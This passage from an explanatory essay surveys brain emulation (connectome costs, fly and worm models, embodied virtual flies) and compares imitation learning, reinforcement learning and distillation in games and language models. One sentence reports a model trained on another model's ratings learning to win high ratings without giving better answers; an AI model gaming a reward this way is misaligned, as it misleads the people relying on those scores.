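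No model could follow a real brain exactly for long. Even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so a tiny error in the starting state soon becomes a large one. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest requiring only that the model's errors be smaller than the brain's own random noise, so that the copy does something the original might have done.

### Computing power at each level of detail

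The rule f can describe a brain at many levels, from the average activity of groups of neurons down to single molecules. Nobody knows which level is detailed enough. The Roadmap estimates what a computer would need to run a human brain in real time at each one:

| What the model tracks | Operations per second | Memory in terabytes |
|---|---|---|
| Average activity of groups of neurons | 10^15 | 10^2 |
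| The spikes of individual neurons | 10^18 | 10^4 |
| Electrical activity in the parts of each neuron | 10^22 | 10^4 |
| Metabolism, the chemistry of small molecules | 10^25 | 10^6 |
| Amounts of each protein | 10^26 | 10^7 |
| Single molecules | 10^43 | 10^14 |

Most of the experts at the workshop behind the Roadmap thought an emulation would need to model the brain at a level of detail somewhere between individual spikes and metabolism. Today's supercomputers are fast enough for the least detailed end of that range, but the most detailed end would take ten million times as much computing power.

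Emulating one brain at the level of single molecules would take nearly as much computing as the most detailed rerun of evolution that Shulman and Bostrom consider. If an emulation needs that much detail, as Richard Jones suspects, it would save very little computing.

*State of Brain Emulation* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), a newer review, is more encouraging about simple models. It estimates that simulating each neuron in a mouse brain takes 0.3 to 4 million operations per second and 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory. At the same rates, the 86 billion neurons of a human brain would take about 10^16.5 to 10^17.5 operations per second and 1,300 to 2,600 terabytes, though human neurons probably require somewhat more. At this scale, memory and the speed at which processors exchange data are tighter limits than arithmetic.

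*CerebroSim* (2026) describes a simulation with 86 billion neurons, about as many as a person has, on 18,432 nodes of a supercomputer. Its large-scale wiring comes from diffusion imaging, a kind of brain scan that follows thick bundles of nerve fibers and can't show which neuron connects to which. The designers left out learning because biologists don't yet know enough about how connections change across the brain to set the values it would need. Nobody has the data to make such a simulation a copy of a particular person's brain.

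### From a living brain to a running model

The work starts with researchers recording the activity of as many neurons as they can in the living animal. They use the recordings to set values that the anatomy doesn't show and to check the finished model. In calcium imaging, the usual method for large numbers of neurons, the neurons make a protein that glows when they are active. A larval zebrafish is transparent and has only about 100,000 neurons, so a microscope can follow around 80 percent of them. But the microscope takes only about one picture a second, and the fastest neurons fire roughly a hundred times between pictures.

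Electrodes can time each spike to the millisecond, but they record from a few thousand neurons at most. The largest recordings in mice cover about a million neurons, or 1 percent of the brain. Zanichelli and colleagues count a recording as whole-brain if it captures more than 90 percent of the neurons at once, and nobody has yet done this in any animal while also detecting single spikes. The closest attempt was probably a recording of 25,000 to 33,000 neurons in one zebrafish larva, made at more than 200 images a second using a protein that responds to voltage instead of calcium.

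The next stage destroys the brain. Technicians preserve it with chemicals, cut it into slices tens of nanometers thick and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. Software lines up the images and follows each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which.

This stage has become much cheaper. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the first connectome, of the worm *C. elegans*, cost about $16,500 per neuron in today's money, and that recent work on larval zebrafish costs about $100 per neuron. At those rates, the whole worm cost around $5 million, and a fish larva, with over 300 times as many neurons, costs around $10 million. Much of the saving came from better software. In 2018, tracing a neuron in a fruit fly's brain took a person 11.2 hours. A later map of about 140,000 fly neurons took 33 person-years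 of corrections, or less than half an hour per neuron.

Even at $100 per neuron, a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion to map, and human neurons are larger and more tangled than a fish's. Bringing the total down to $1 billion would require a price of about one cent per neuron, nearly 10,000 times lower, whereas the price fell 165-fold over the roughly 40 years between the worm and the fish. The images would also take up 2 to 2.8 billion terabytes, although new compression methods can shrink such data by up to 128 times. The largest piece of human brain imaged in enough detail so far is about one cubic millimeter, less than a millionth of the whole. It contains about 16,000 cells, and people have fully checked 104 of them.

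Modelers then have to turn the connectome into a working model. Electron microscope images show where two neurons meet, but they show little about the chemicals and receptors that determine how strongly one affects the other. Expansion microscopy may help, because it preserves labels attached to particular proteins while swelling the tissue with a gel until the connections are visible under an ordinary light microscope. For now, modelers take most of the missing values from other experiments, infer them from the type of neuron, or adjust them until the model's activity resembles recorded neural activity. Finally, they connect the model to a simulated body, so that its output changes its sensory input.

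### Forty years with the worm

Emulating a brain probably takes more than a connectome, the map of its wiring. Biologists published the wiring of the worm *C. elegans* in 1986, after 15 years of work. As of September 2025, according to Zanichelli and colleagues, the best models of the worm reproduced only a few of its behaviors.

OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, produced a simulated worm that crawls. But its signals ran only from the neurons to the body, so the worm could not react to its surroundings. BAAIWorm, published in 2024, added signals from the senses back to the neurons. It has 96 muscles and detailed models of 136 neurons, and it zigzags toward an attractive chemical as real worms do. Its designers could check only five of the neuron models against electrical recordings from real neurons. They adjusted the strengths of the connections until the network's overall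 activity resembled a real worm's.

Another team trained artificial networks on recordings from 284 worms, without using the wiring. The networks could predict a worm's neural activity up to about 20 seconds ahead. The researchers estimate that extending this to about two minutes would take recordings from 8,400 worms. A network like this is a simulation rather than an emulation, because its training doesn't make it work internally as a worm does.

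One reason for the slow progress is that the connectome leaves out many of the signals between neurons. In 2023, researchers activated neurons in the worm's head with light and measured the responses of others, covering 23,433 pairs. The signals often took different routes from the ones the wiring suggested. Some travel outside the synapses as neuropeptides, small molecules that one neuron releases and others some distance away can detect. The worm has more than 300 neuropeptides, and none of the simulations in the review included them.

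The worm's history is good evidence that wiring alone isn't enough, but it is weaker evidence against emulation in general, because nobody has collected the other measurements. Biologists first controlled the worm's neurons with light in 2005, and tracking 302 tiny cells inside a bending animal is still difficult. The field is also small, and Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation.

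The worm may also be harder to emulate than its size suggests. Most of its neurons seem to signal with gradual changes in voltage instead of spikes, and it relies heavily on neuropeptides. Up to half of the synaptic connections can differ between two normal worms of the same age and sex. This might mean that a copy can get many connections wrong and still work, or that something else in each worm compensates for its particular wiring and would have to be copied too.

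### One constant for a whole fly

The most impressive result so far comes from a much larger brain and a much simpler model. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, turned the connectome of an adult fruit fly's brain into a network of 127,400 identical neurons. Each one has a voltage v, which rests at −52 millivolts. If v reaches −45, the neuron fires and v returns to −52. In between, with time in milliseconds, it follows two equations:

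dv/dt = (g − (v + 52)) / 20

dg/dt = −g / 5

Here g is the combined input from other neurons, which fades within a few milliseconds. When a neuron fires, it raises the g of each neuron it connects to by 0.275 per synapse if it is excitatory, or lowers it by the same amount if it is inhibitory. With these values, about 160 excitatory synapses have to act at once to make a resting neuron fire.

The researchers took all the other values from earlier work and fitted only the 0.275. They chose it so that when the fly's sugar-sensing neurons fired 100 times a second, a motor neuron called MN9 fired at about 80 percent of its maximum rate. MN9 lifts part of the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube.

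They then used the model to predict the results of experiments on real flies. In the largest test, they switched on 106 types of neuron one at a time. The model predicted that 11 of them would make the fly lift its proboscis, and 10 did. It predicted no effect for the other 95, but four of those also made the fly lift it. The model's overall accuracy was 95 percent, only eight points above what it would have scored by predicting "no effect" every time. The 10 hits out of 11 are more impressive, because 11 types picked at random would have included only one or two that worked.

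The model also predicted that a group of taste neurons called Ir94e would hold the proboscis back, except when the sugar signal was strong. This prediction was new, as biologists had suggested that these neurons attract flies to weak salt. When the researchers activated the neurons with light in real flies, the flies extended the proboscis less often for weak sugar water but still did so for strong sugar water, as predicted.

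Another success involved grooming. Two groups of touch neurons in the antennae connect directly to a cell that helps start grooming, one through 103 synapses and the other through 78. From the synapse counts alone, one would expect both groups to activate it, but in the model only the first did so strongly, and recordings from real flies showed the same result. The reason may be that the second group also excites three other neurons that, in the model, seem to inhibit the same cell, but nobody has yet tested this explanation.

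Of the 164 predictions the researchers could test, 91 percent were right. Without the test of 106 types, the figure was 84 percent. When they randomly shuffled the connection strengths, MN9 responded to sugar in only 1 of 100 simulations, while it responded in every simulation with the real wiring. This comparison slightly favors the real wiring, because the researchers had fitted the value 0.275 to make MN9 respond to sugar in that network. The predictions about other neurons are better evidence that the wiring matters.

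The model's failures show what a wiring diagram leaves out. Its neurons are silent until excited, so inhibiting a silent neuron has no effect. The researchers think this is why it missed a cell type called Phantom, which may work by switching off another inhibitory neuron. It also missed a cell type called Usnea, which appears to depend on neuropeptides. The model also lacks direct electrical contacts between neurons, internal states such as hunger, and learning.

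The model also depends on an assumption about chemistry. About a quarter of the fly's neurons probably release glutamate, which can excite or inhibit depending on the receptor. Shiu and colleagues assumed that it always inhibits. When they assumed the opposite and kept the synapse counts the same, the model no longer predicted that bitter tastes suppress feeding, and its false alarm rate in the test of 106 types rose from 1 to 16 percent.

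### Flies with bodies

In March 2026, Eon Systems, a San Francisco company where Philip Shiu is head of engineering, released a video of a virtual fly that walks toward food, stops to clean its antennae and then eats. According to The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, the company said it had "uploaded" a fly brain. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes the work more modestly, as an integration of published parts. The brain is Shiu's model, with a separate model of the visual system attached. The body is NeuroMechFly, a simulated fly with 87 joints whose shape comes from an X-ray scan.

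The brain model and the virtual body exchange information every 15 milliseconds. Sugar in the virtual world activates taste neurons, and virtual dust activates touch neurons in the antennae. The brain model then calculates which neurons fire. A fly has more than 1,000 descending neurons, which carry commands from the brain to the body, but the program uses only a few output neurons to control behavior. Two of them steer, one sets the walking speed, and others trigger grooming. The neuron MN9 triggers feeding. Separate controllers, trained to imitate recordings of real flies walking, turn these signals into leg movements.

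Eon Systems compares this to predicting where a car will go from the steering wheel and pedals without modeling the engine. That is a reasonable way to build a demonstration, but it means the connectome does not produce the steps. Its staff also chose by hand how strongly each signal affects the body. They call the visual input somewhat "decorative" because it has little influence on what the fly does. They also say the result does not prove that structure alone is enough to recover all of a fly's behavior.

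Among other things, Eon's fly lacked the nerve cord, which carries signals between the brain and the body, much as a spinal cord does. In September 2026, researchers at Google and at Janelia, a laboratory in Virginia, published a complete map of a male fly's central nervous system, including the cord. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* calls it the largest brain map to date. *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome* (Bates, Phelps and colleagues, 2026) presents another map that covers both brain and cord.

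Computing power is no longer an obstacle to emulating an animal of this size. *Fly Rig Anatomy* (2026) describes a hobby project that runs all 166,700 neurons of the male map on a single consumer graphics card, at about 1.5 times real-time speed. It uses the same values as Shiu and colleagues. A webcam serves as the eyes, and the motor neurons drive a small walking machine.

Within days of the release, people had posted videos of the fly's brain apparently playing Doom and Beat Saber, a game in which the player slices blocks in time to music. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault (2026) found that most of the demonstrations whose code he could find did not run a complete loop from the senses through the connectome to movement. The Beat Saber fly had been overtrained on one song and failed on others, so it made little use of what it saw. Mineault writes that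 "the connectome is beside the point" in other projects, which trained a flexible program on top of the connectome or adjusted the connectome itself until it played well.

### The digital sphinx

Bing Wen Brunton, a biologist at the University of Washington, and her colleagues made the same point by attaching a simulation of the worm's connectome to a virtual fly's body. *C. elegans* has no legs, and its last common ancestor with the fly lived more than 500 million years ago. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* explains that the body sends sensory signals to the worm's neurons, and an artificial network turns the activity of the worm's motor neurons into commands for the fly's leg muscles. The researchers trained this network by reinforcement learning, after which the fly walked realistically. They called the result a digital sphinx and published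 the work in eLife in August 2026.

The worm's wiring contains no information about how to walk on six legs, so the trained network must have supplied it. Benjamin Cowley, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory who was not involved, told The Transmitter that even 300 neurons produce enough varied activity for a trained network to map onto leg movements. Srinivas Turaga, who leads a research group at Janelia, said a random network connected to NeuroMechFly the way Eon did it might also produce walking. According to the article, Eon used reinforcement learning to join its parts, whereas the company describes controllers trained by imitation, but in both accounts the walking comes from a trained component. Shiu agreed that Eon's fly was not "a full blown copy".

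Lifelike behavior is therefore weak evidence of a faithful copy, because an unfaithful one with a trained interface would probably show it too. Suppose a faithful copy would walk realistically 99 times in 100 and an unfaithful one 95 times in 100. Seeing the fly walk realistically would then raise the odds that it was faithful by only about 4 percent.

The predictions about Ir94e neurons are much better evidence, even though a fly holding back its proboscis is less impressive to watch than one walking toward a banana. Nobody had trained the model to make them, and a network with the wrong wiring would probably have got them wrong. Cowley recommends a similar check for models with bodies, replacing the connectome with a random one to see whether the behavior changes. Researchers can also silence one neuron in both the model and the animal, or test both in a situation that wasn't part of the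 training. Zanichelli and colleagues call for standard tests like these, which the field still lacks.

### Measurement in place of search

The third premise of the argument from copying was that people can read the part that was hard to find, at a feasible cost. Emulation would do this through a long list of measurements instead of a search. A laboratory that has mapped a thousand neurons knows how much it spent on them and how many are left, whereas a thousand failed attempts in a search don't show whether the next one will work. The laboratory can also buy more microscopes and divide the work among them.

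Mapping the structure of a bigger brain seems to require mainly more time and money, because preserved tissue keeps still for as long as the microscopes need. Recording from a living brain is harder, because researchers have to get light or electrodes deep into the tissue without damaging it. Zanichelli and colleagues expect complete recordings of mammalian brains to remain out of reach for the foreseeable future. They propose learning how structure relates to function in small animals, where researchers can measure both, and using that to work out the missing values for larger brains.

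Some early results suggest that this could work. Researchers used the wiring of a single larval zebrafish to model about 3,000 neurons that help control the eyes. The model correctly predicted how strongly different groups of neurons respond to eye position in 20 other fish. A model of the fly's visual system has about 45,000 neurons but only 734 adjustable values, because neurons of the same type share them. When researchers trained it to detect motion, it developed responses that biologists had already found in real flies. It did much worse when they removed the correct wiring or changed which connections excite and which inhibit.

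The number of experiments may also be manageable. A fly's 140,000 neurons form about 20 billion ordered pairs, which is far too many to test. But only about 0.01 percent of pairs share a synapse, and if the rest have no direct effect on each other, about 2 million remain. That assumption needs care, because the worm's neuropeptides can carry signals between neurons that share no synapse.

Researchers are preparing a more direct test. They recorded over 70,000 neurons in one zebrafish larva for two hours while it performed nine tasks, and they are now mapping the same animal's wiring. Datasets that combine activity and wiring from one individual are very rare. If a model built from this fish's wiring could predict its activity in a task held back from the model, that would be good evidence that wiring data can replace some of the missing recordings.

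If structure doesn't determine the remaining values, researchers will have to search for them by adjusting the model until it behaves correctly. Modern training methods would make this search much faster than evolution's, but it could easily end in the wrong place, as it did for the sphinx. Many different sets of values can produce the same recordings, so a good fit does not show that the values are right. Researchers can rule out some of the wrong sets by disturbing particular neurons and measuring the effects, but they have few opportunities to do that in people.

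Researchers also don't yet know how much detail an emulation needs, so they can't say how many things they would have to measure. If wiring and cell types are enough, the main obstacle is the price per neuron, which has to fall nearly 10,000-fold. If an emulation also needs the neuropeptides, receptors and internal chemistry of each cell, researchers have not finished taking the necessary measurements even for the worm.

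Learning is the biggest gap for anyone who wants human-level AI from an emulation. Mineault points out that flies' brains are very similar to one another and that their wiring drives most of what they do, whereas the mammalian cortex depends much more on learning. A fly model can still feed and groom if its connections are fixed, but a human emulation with that limit would be like a person who can no longer form lasting memories, and it could not learn a new job. To avoid this, its makers would need to measure how each kind of synapse changes with experience, but a scan of a dead brain shows only the result of past changes.

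## How recorded examples shorten a machine's search

Engineers can also copy what people do without a brain scan or a theory of how the brain works. In imitation learning, they record people performing a task and train a system to respond as those people did. The usual alternative is reinforcement learning, in which the system learns by trial and error. Comparing the two on the same task gives some idea of how much searching the recordings saved.

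Many of the clearest comparisons come from games and date from 2017 to 2023. The scores are out of date, but the reasons for them still apply.

### A reward at the end of a long chain

Suppose a task takes n correct choices in a row, with k options each time, and the learner gets a reward only after the last one. A learner that chooses at random needs about k^n attempts to get the whole sequence right. For the five-dial lock, k is 10 and n is 5, so it needs about 100,000 attempts.

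Now suppose someone has recorded a successful attempt, and the learner can start from any point in it. It starts one choice from the end, where it needs about k attempts to find the reward. It then starts two choices from the end and again needs about k attempts, because it has already learned the last choice. By the time it has worked back to the beginning, it has made about k × n attempts, or 50 for the lock. The attempts get longer as the starting point moves back, so the total number of choices grows roughly with n², which is still far less than k^n.

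Salimans and Chen (2018), in *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, compared learning with and without a recorded demonstration on a toy task in which the learner walks along a cliff. At each position, one action moves it forward and the other sends it over the edge and back to the start. The number of steps needed grew exponentially with the length of the cliff when the learner always started at the beginning, but only quadratically when it started from points in the recording.

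The recording saves this much only because the reward comes at the end. If the lock clicked whenever a dial was right, a thief could open it in about 50 tries without a recording. Recorded examples should therefore help most with tasks that bring no reward until they are nearly complete, like evolving a wing.

### Fifteen minutes of Montezuma's Revenge

Montezuma's Revenge is an old Atari game in which the player explores rooms full of traps. To reach the first key, the player has to climb down a ladder, a rope and another ladder, jump over a skull and climb a third ladder. A program that presses buttons at random earns a reward about once in half a million steps.

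Salimans and Chen gave their program a single recording of play, about 15 minutes long, that scored 71,500 points. They had made it with a tool that let them rewind the game and correct mistakes. The program started near the end of the recording. Whenever at least 20 percent of its attempts did as well as the recording from that point on, the starting point moved a little earlier, until the program was playing the whole game. It then scored 74,500. It picked up more diamonds than the researchers had, and it used a key that reappears after a while, which they hadn't known about. Of the earlier methods they list, the best without human examples had scored 6,600, and the best that imitated human play had scored 41,098.

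The recording replaced only part of the search. Training still took two weeks on 128 graphics processors and about 50 billion frames, which is at least 26 years of play at normal speed. The game is deterministic, meaning that the same button presses always have the same result, so replaying the recording would have scored 71,500 without any training. Training added 3,000 points and a limited ability to cope with variation. When the researchers made the program repeat its previous action a quarter of the time, its average score fell to 10,000.

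The researchers could not get the method to work fully on two other Atari games, Gravitar and Pitfall. It also requires restarting the task from any moment in the recording, which is easy in a simulation but usually impossible outside one.

### Minecraft from 70,000 hours of video

In Minecraft, players dig up blocks in a randomly generated world and turn them into tools. Proficient players need about 20 minutes and 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions to get a diamond. A learner that presses keys at random is very unlikely to get even its first piece of wood. Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022), in *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, point out that a player has to attack a tree for 60 consecutive actions, or three seconds, to get a log. If the learner attacks half the time, its chance of doing this on any given try is 1 in 2^60. At that rate, it would need about 3.7 billion years on average to get its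 first log, which is almost as long as evolution took to produce a civilization.

Baker and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, collected about 70,000 hours of usable web video of people playing. The videos did not show which keys the players pressed, so the researchers paid people to play while software recorded their keys. They used 1,962 hours of these recordings to train a network that works out the keys pressed at each moment from the frames before and after it. The network identified 90.6 percent of key presses correctly in new recordings. The researchers used it to label the web videos, and then trained an agent to predict what a player would press next.

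The agent learned to chop trees, swim and hunt. But it made only 0.19 crafting tables an hour, compared with 5.44 for the paid players, and it got no further towards a diamond. The researchers then let it practice by reinforcement learning in 10-minute games, with a reward for each item on the way to a diamond pickaxe. They compared three starting points:

| Training before reinforcement learning | Result after reinforcement learning |
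|---|---|
| None | Almost no reward; never collected logs reliably |
| Imitation of 70,000 hours of video | Mined iron ore and made furnaces, but never made iron |
| The same, then imitation of videos about the start of the game | Found diamonds in almost 20% of games and made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5% |

People with the same goal and time limit found diamonds in 15 percent of games and made the pickaxe in 12 percent.

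Neither imitation nor practice worked alone. Even the first of the rewards along the way was too far away for an untrained agent to reach. An agent that had first learned by imitation could reach it often enough to improve with practice. The researchers also had to penalize the agent for drifting too far from the behavior it had imitated. Without the penalty, it stopped making progress, probably because it forgot later skills, such as making a pickaxe, while it was still learning to chop wood.

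### Go without human games

AlphaGo, the first program to beat a Go champion, began by learning to predict human experts' moves and then improved by playing against itself. In October 2017 its developers announced AlphaGo Zero, a successor that used no human games. It started from completely random play and after three days won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players (Silver and Hassabis, 2017).

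*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes the method. Before each move, the program looked ahead by running 1,600 simulations, guided by a neural network. The network then learned to predict the moves this search favored and the winner of the game. As the network improved, so did the search, which gave the network better moves to learn from. The program played 4.9 million games in the three days, which would take someone playing one game a day more than 13,000 years.

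The 100–0 result makes human games look less useful than they were, because AlphaGo Zero also had a better network. Silver and colleagues found that two changes to the network's design each added about 600 points on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four. To separate the effect of self-play, they trained a network of the same design to imitate human experts. This network was stronger at first and remained better at predicting experts' moves, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours of training.

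That comparison is between pure imitation and pure search, since the imitator never practiced. AlphaGo Master comes closer to testing whether human examples help a program that also practices. It used the same basic method as AlphaGo Zero, but with human games and some hand-designed features. A larger AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master. In Go, then, human examples gave a head start that soon stopped mattering. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered common human corner sequences, then came to play previously unknown variations more often.

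### Diamonds without human video

Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023) reported a similar result in Minecraft within a year of OpenAI's. In *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, they trained a program called Dreamer to find diamonds without any human data. Nature published the work in 2025 as *Mastering Diverse Control Tasks through World Models*. Dreamer learns a world model, a network that predicts what will happen after each action, and then practices on those predictions, so it learns much more from each minute in the real game.

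Every copy of Dreamer that the researchers trained on Minecraft found a diamond within 100 million steps, or about 58 days of play at normal speed. The training took nine days on one graphics processor. For OpenAI's agent, the first stage of imitation alone had taken nine days on 720 processors. Dreamer still needed far more play than a person does. Scientific American (2025) reports that expert players find a diamond in 20 to 30 minutes and that novices take longer.

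The two agents did not face the same task, however. Dreamer used simpler controls from a research competition, along with a setting that made blocks easier to break, because a learner acting partly at random would struggle to keep a key pressed. That difficulty had made an untrained agent very unlikely to get even a first log in OpenAI's version. Hafner and colleagues also counted how many copies of Dreamer ever found a diamond during training, while Baker and colleagues counted the share of games in which their trained agent found one. Dreamer therefore shows that a program can find diamonds without examples, but not that it could have done so with a player's mouse and keyboard.

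AlphaGo Zero and Dreamer both learned in simulations that took little compute and could be restarted as often as needed. Both also had a clear measure of success and rewards that a beginner could reach. AlphaGo Zero always faced an opponent of its own strength, so one side won even when it played at random. Dreamer got a reward for each of 12 items on the way to a diamond. The k^n calculation hardly applied to either, because something other than a human example had already divided the task into manageable steps. A program learning to treat patients could not make 4.9 million attempts, and doctors might disagree about which ones had gone well.

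### Copying a model that has already searched

The recorded examples can also come from a machine. In distillation, developers train one model on the outputs of a stronger one. The Chinese company DeepSeek compared distillation with reinforcement learning when it released its R1 model in January 2025.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) showed that search could succeed without worked solutions to imitate. DeepSeek took a large pretrained language model and rewarded it for correct final answers in mathematics, programming and logic. During this training, the model's score on AIME 2024, an American high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. The full R1 model went through further stages, some of which used examples.

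The company then tested whether a smaller model could do the same. It trained two versions of a 32-billion-parameter model made by Alibaba. One practiced on mathematics, programming and science problems for over 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning. The other learned to imitate 800,000 samples produced with R1, without any reinforcement learning of its own.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond (science) | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
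|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32B model, own reinforcement learning | 47.0% | 91.6% | 55.0% | 40.2% |
| 32B model, imitating R1 | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% | 57.2% |
| R1 itself | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% | 65.9% |

The imitator won on all four tests, though it did not match R1. Once R1 had found good ways of reasoning, a smaller model could learn many of them without repeating the search. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) reports that training on a small number of examples can be enough to beat reinforcement learning from the same base model. The distilled model more often tried several approaches and reflected on its own reasoning, so it may have learned a way of working from the examples more than a set of facts.

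Imitation's advantage looks less secure in later results. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares models built on the same 32-billion-parameter base. On three reasoning tests, a model trained by a newer reinforcement learning method averaged 93.6 percent, and the version distilled from R1 averaged 91.4. Another model trained by reinforcement learning averaged only 85.1, possibly because its practice questions were too easy. DeepSeek's comparison shows only that imitation beat one particular search, and a better search could have changed the result. But all the scores on these three tests are high, which leaves less room for a difference than there is on AIME.

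Distillation has also become a political issue. In September 2026, federal agencies accused six Chinese companies of training on American models (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US*). Observers disagree about how much this closed the gap between Chinese and American models. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) calls distillation's influence "plausibly significant", while analysts in Osmonbekov's article say it is not the only explanation for the narrowing gap.

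### Mistakes that the examples never covered

Imitation has a well-known weakness, which is easiest to see in driving. Good drivers stay near the middle of the lane, so recordings of them contain few examples of a car drifting towards the edge. If an imitator steers slightly wrong, it enters a situation it has rarely seen, where it is more likely to make another mistake and move even further from anything in the recordings.

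If an imitator has a small probability ε of making a mistake at each step and can never recover from one, it will spend about εT²/2 of T steps off course, as long as εT is small. If it could recover immediately from every mistake, it would spend only about εT steps off course. With one mistake per thousand steps and a task of 100 steps, that is about 5 steps off course instead of 0.1. At the same error rate, the chance of making no mistakes over the 24,000 actions it takes to find a diamond in Minecraft is about 1 in 27 billion. Most wrong key presses in the game do little harm, but an agent still has to be able to recover from mistakes, and skilled players seldom show how.

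The Montezuma's Revenge program had a related problem, in that small disturbances made it lose most of its score. It learned by practicing rather than by copying key presses, but its practice always started from the recorded path. The researchers say that disturbances like these also lower people's scores, though by less.

Practice can help because it puts the learner in the situations that its own mistakes create. An expert could also watch the learner and show it what to do after each mistake, but the expert would have to be present, because a recording made in advance can't provide corrections it doesn't already contain.

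### When search catches up

Human examples helped both game-playing projects get results sooner. AlphaGo beat its first professional in 2015, two years before its developers announced that they could do without human games. OpenAI's Minecraft agent came out seven months before Dreamer. Search without human examples caught up quickly in these cases because trials took little time and computation, success was easy to measure and the first rewards were reachable. When a task lacks one of these conditions, a recording can remain useful for much longer.

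A robot learning by trial and error can break things, and it can't practice faster than real time. For this reason, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, returned to human recordings to test whether their next program, Dreamer 4, could learn to find diamonds in Minecraft without playing the game during training. Dreamer 4 learned a world model from 2,541 hours of play by OpenAI's paid players, then practiced by reinforcement learning inside that model. Unlike its predecessor, it had to use ordinary mouse and keyboard actions.

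In 60-minute games, Dreamer 4 made an iron pickaxe 29 percent of the time and found a diamond 0.7 percent. An agent that learned only by imitation, starting from a Google model trained on images and text, made the pickaxe in 11 percent of games. Besides moves to copy, the recordings gave Dreamer 4 examples of how the game responds, which let it try out actions that nobody had recorded. This only partly solves the imitator's problem, because diamonds were still rare and a world model learned from recordings may be wrong about situations they don't contain.

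Other tasks have no reliable score. DeepSeek found it hard to define good rewards for creative writing and open-ended questions, so it used examples for these instead. When DeepSeek trained a model for too long on another model's ratings, the model learned to get high ratings without giving better answers. More computing power would not have fixed this, because the search was selecting for the ratings themselves.

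Many human abilities can't be simulated efficiently or scored clearly. Evolution could search for them because animals' lives served as the trials and reproductive success as the score, but the search took hundreds of millions of years. Engineers who want the same abilities sooner have good reason to start from what people have already recorded.

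## What human text passes on and what it leaves behind

Text is the largest record of human behavior that developers have trained machines to imitate. In pretraining, a language model is given part of a document and assigns a probability to every possible next token. If it assigns probability p to the token the writer used, its error is −log₂ p bits, which is 1 bit when p is one half and about 10 bits when p is one in a thousand. Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the average error over trillions of tokens.

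Training a model on human text copies behavior, since nobody examines a brain. It works like the first stage of training OpenAI's Minecraft agent, with words in place of key presses. The Minecraft agent clearly copied a skill, but it is harder to say what a model copies from so much human writing. It might copy the brain's way of learning, the skills of an educated adult, or the knowledge built up over many generations. Evolution produced the way of learning, and people added most of the knowledge later. A model could therefore have much of the knowledge and still lack what was hard to evolve.

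### A substitute for evolution

Andrej Karpathy, an early member of OpenAI who later led Tesla's self-driving work, thinks pretraining does for machines roughly what evolution did for animals, only less well. A zebra runs after its mother within minutes of birth, so most of that ability must be inborn. Karpathy writes in his essay *Animals vs Ghosts* (2025) that developers are not going to rerun evolution, but they do have a vast number of internet documents. He calls training on these "our crappy evolution", a practical way to give a system a starting point before it learns from rewards.

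In an October 2025 interview, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, Karpathy described an early OpenAI project in which he tried to train an agent from scratch to use web pages with a keyboard and mouse. Agents like this stumbled around and earned rewards too rarely to learn. Developers now train similar agents on top of a pretrained language model, and Karpathy finds them far more competent.

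Patel objected that evolution gave animals an algorithm for finding knowledge, whereas pretraining supplies the knowledge itself. Karpathy replied that during pretraining a model picks up facts but also develops internal procedures for solving problems. These include in-context learning, the ability to learn from the text in a prompt without any change to the model's parameters. For example, a model given pairs of numbers that lie on a line can work out the next pair. Some researchers have found signs that small networks do this by running something like gradient descent internally, though others dispute this.

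Karpathy would like to keep these procedures and remove much of the factual knowledge, leaving what he calls a "cognitive core". He suspects that models rely too heavily on memorized knowledge and do worse on tasks unlike anything on the internet.

A calculation by Patel shows why a model has to learn procedures. Meta trained the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, so its parameters can hold only about 0.07 bits per token. English text carries roughly 1 bit per character, or 4 per token, so the model could store less than 2 percent of its training text even with perfect compression. It can do well only by keeping rules that apply widely, as a genome must do to describe a brain.

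### Knowledge that outlives the people who found it

The AI researcher Quintin Pope considers culture more important than anything in the brain. In most species, what an animal learns is lost when it dies and only its genes carry information forward, but people also pass on some of what they learn. Pope (2023) estimates how much difference this makes in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*. If a brain updates itself twice a second, it makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation, while evolution makes one. Even if only a ten-thousandth of what each generation learns enters the culture, culture advances about 100,000 times faster than genes.

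The inputs are guesses, and an update to a brain may not be comparable with a generation of natural selection. But culture would keep its advantage unless the estimate were wrong by several orders of magnitude. On Pope's account, brains improved gradually, and human abilities took off once people could build on what earlier generations had learned. He wrote this to argue against expecting a similar jump in AI, because developers don't discard what has been learned between one model and the next in the way that people's learning is lost when they die. Models can learn from the same human text and from one another's outputs.

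This suggests a way around at least part of the evolutionary search. Evolution had to produce a brain that could sustain a culture, and people then spent tens of thousands of years adding useful ideas to that culture. A developer who trains a model on the results doesn't have to evolve such a brain or wait for the ideas to accumulate. But a model that learns these ideas doesn't necessarily learn how to add to them. Karpathy answered "Yes and no" when Patel put Pope's argument to him. He said in 2025 that language models had no culture of their own, because none of them was writing books for other models to read or keeping a growing store of notes for its own purposes.

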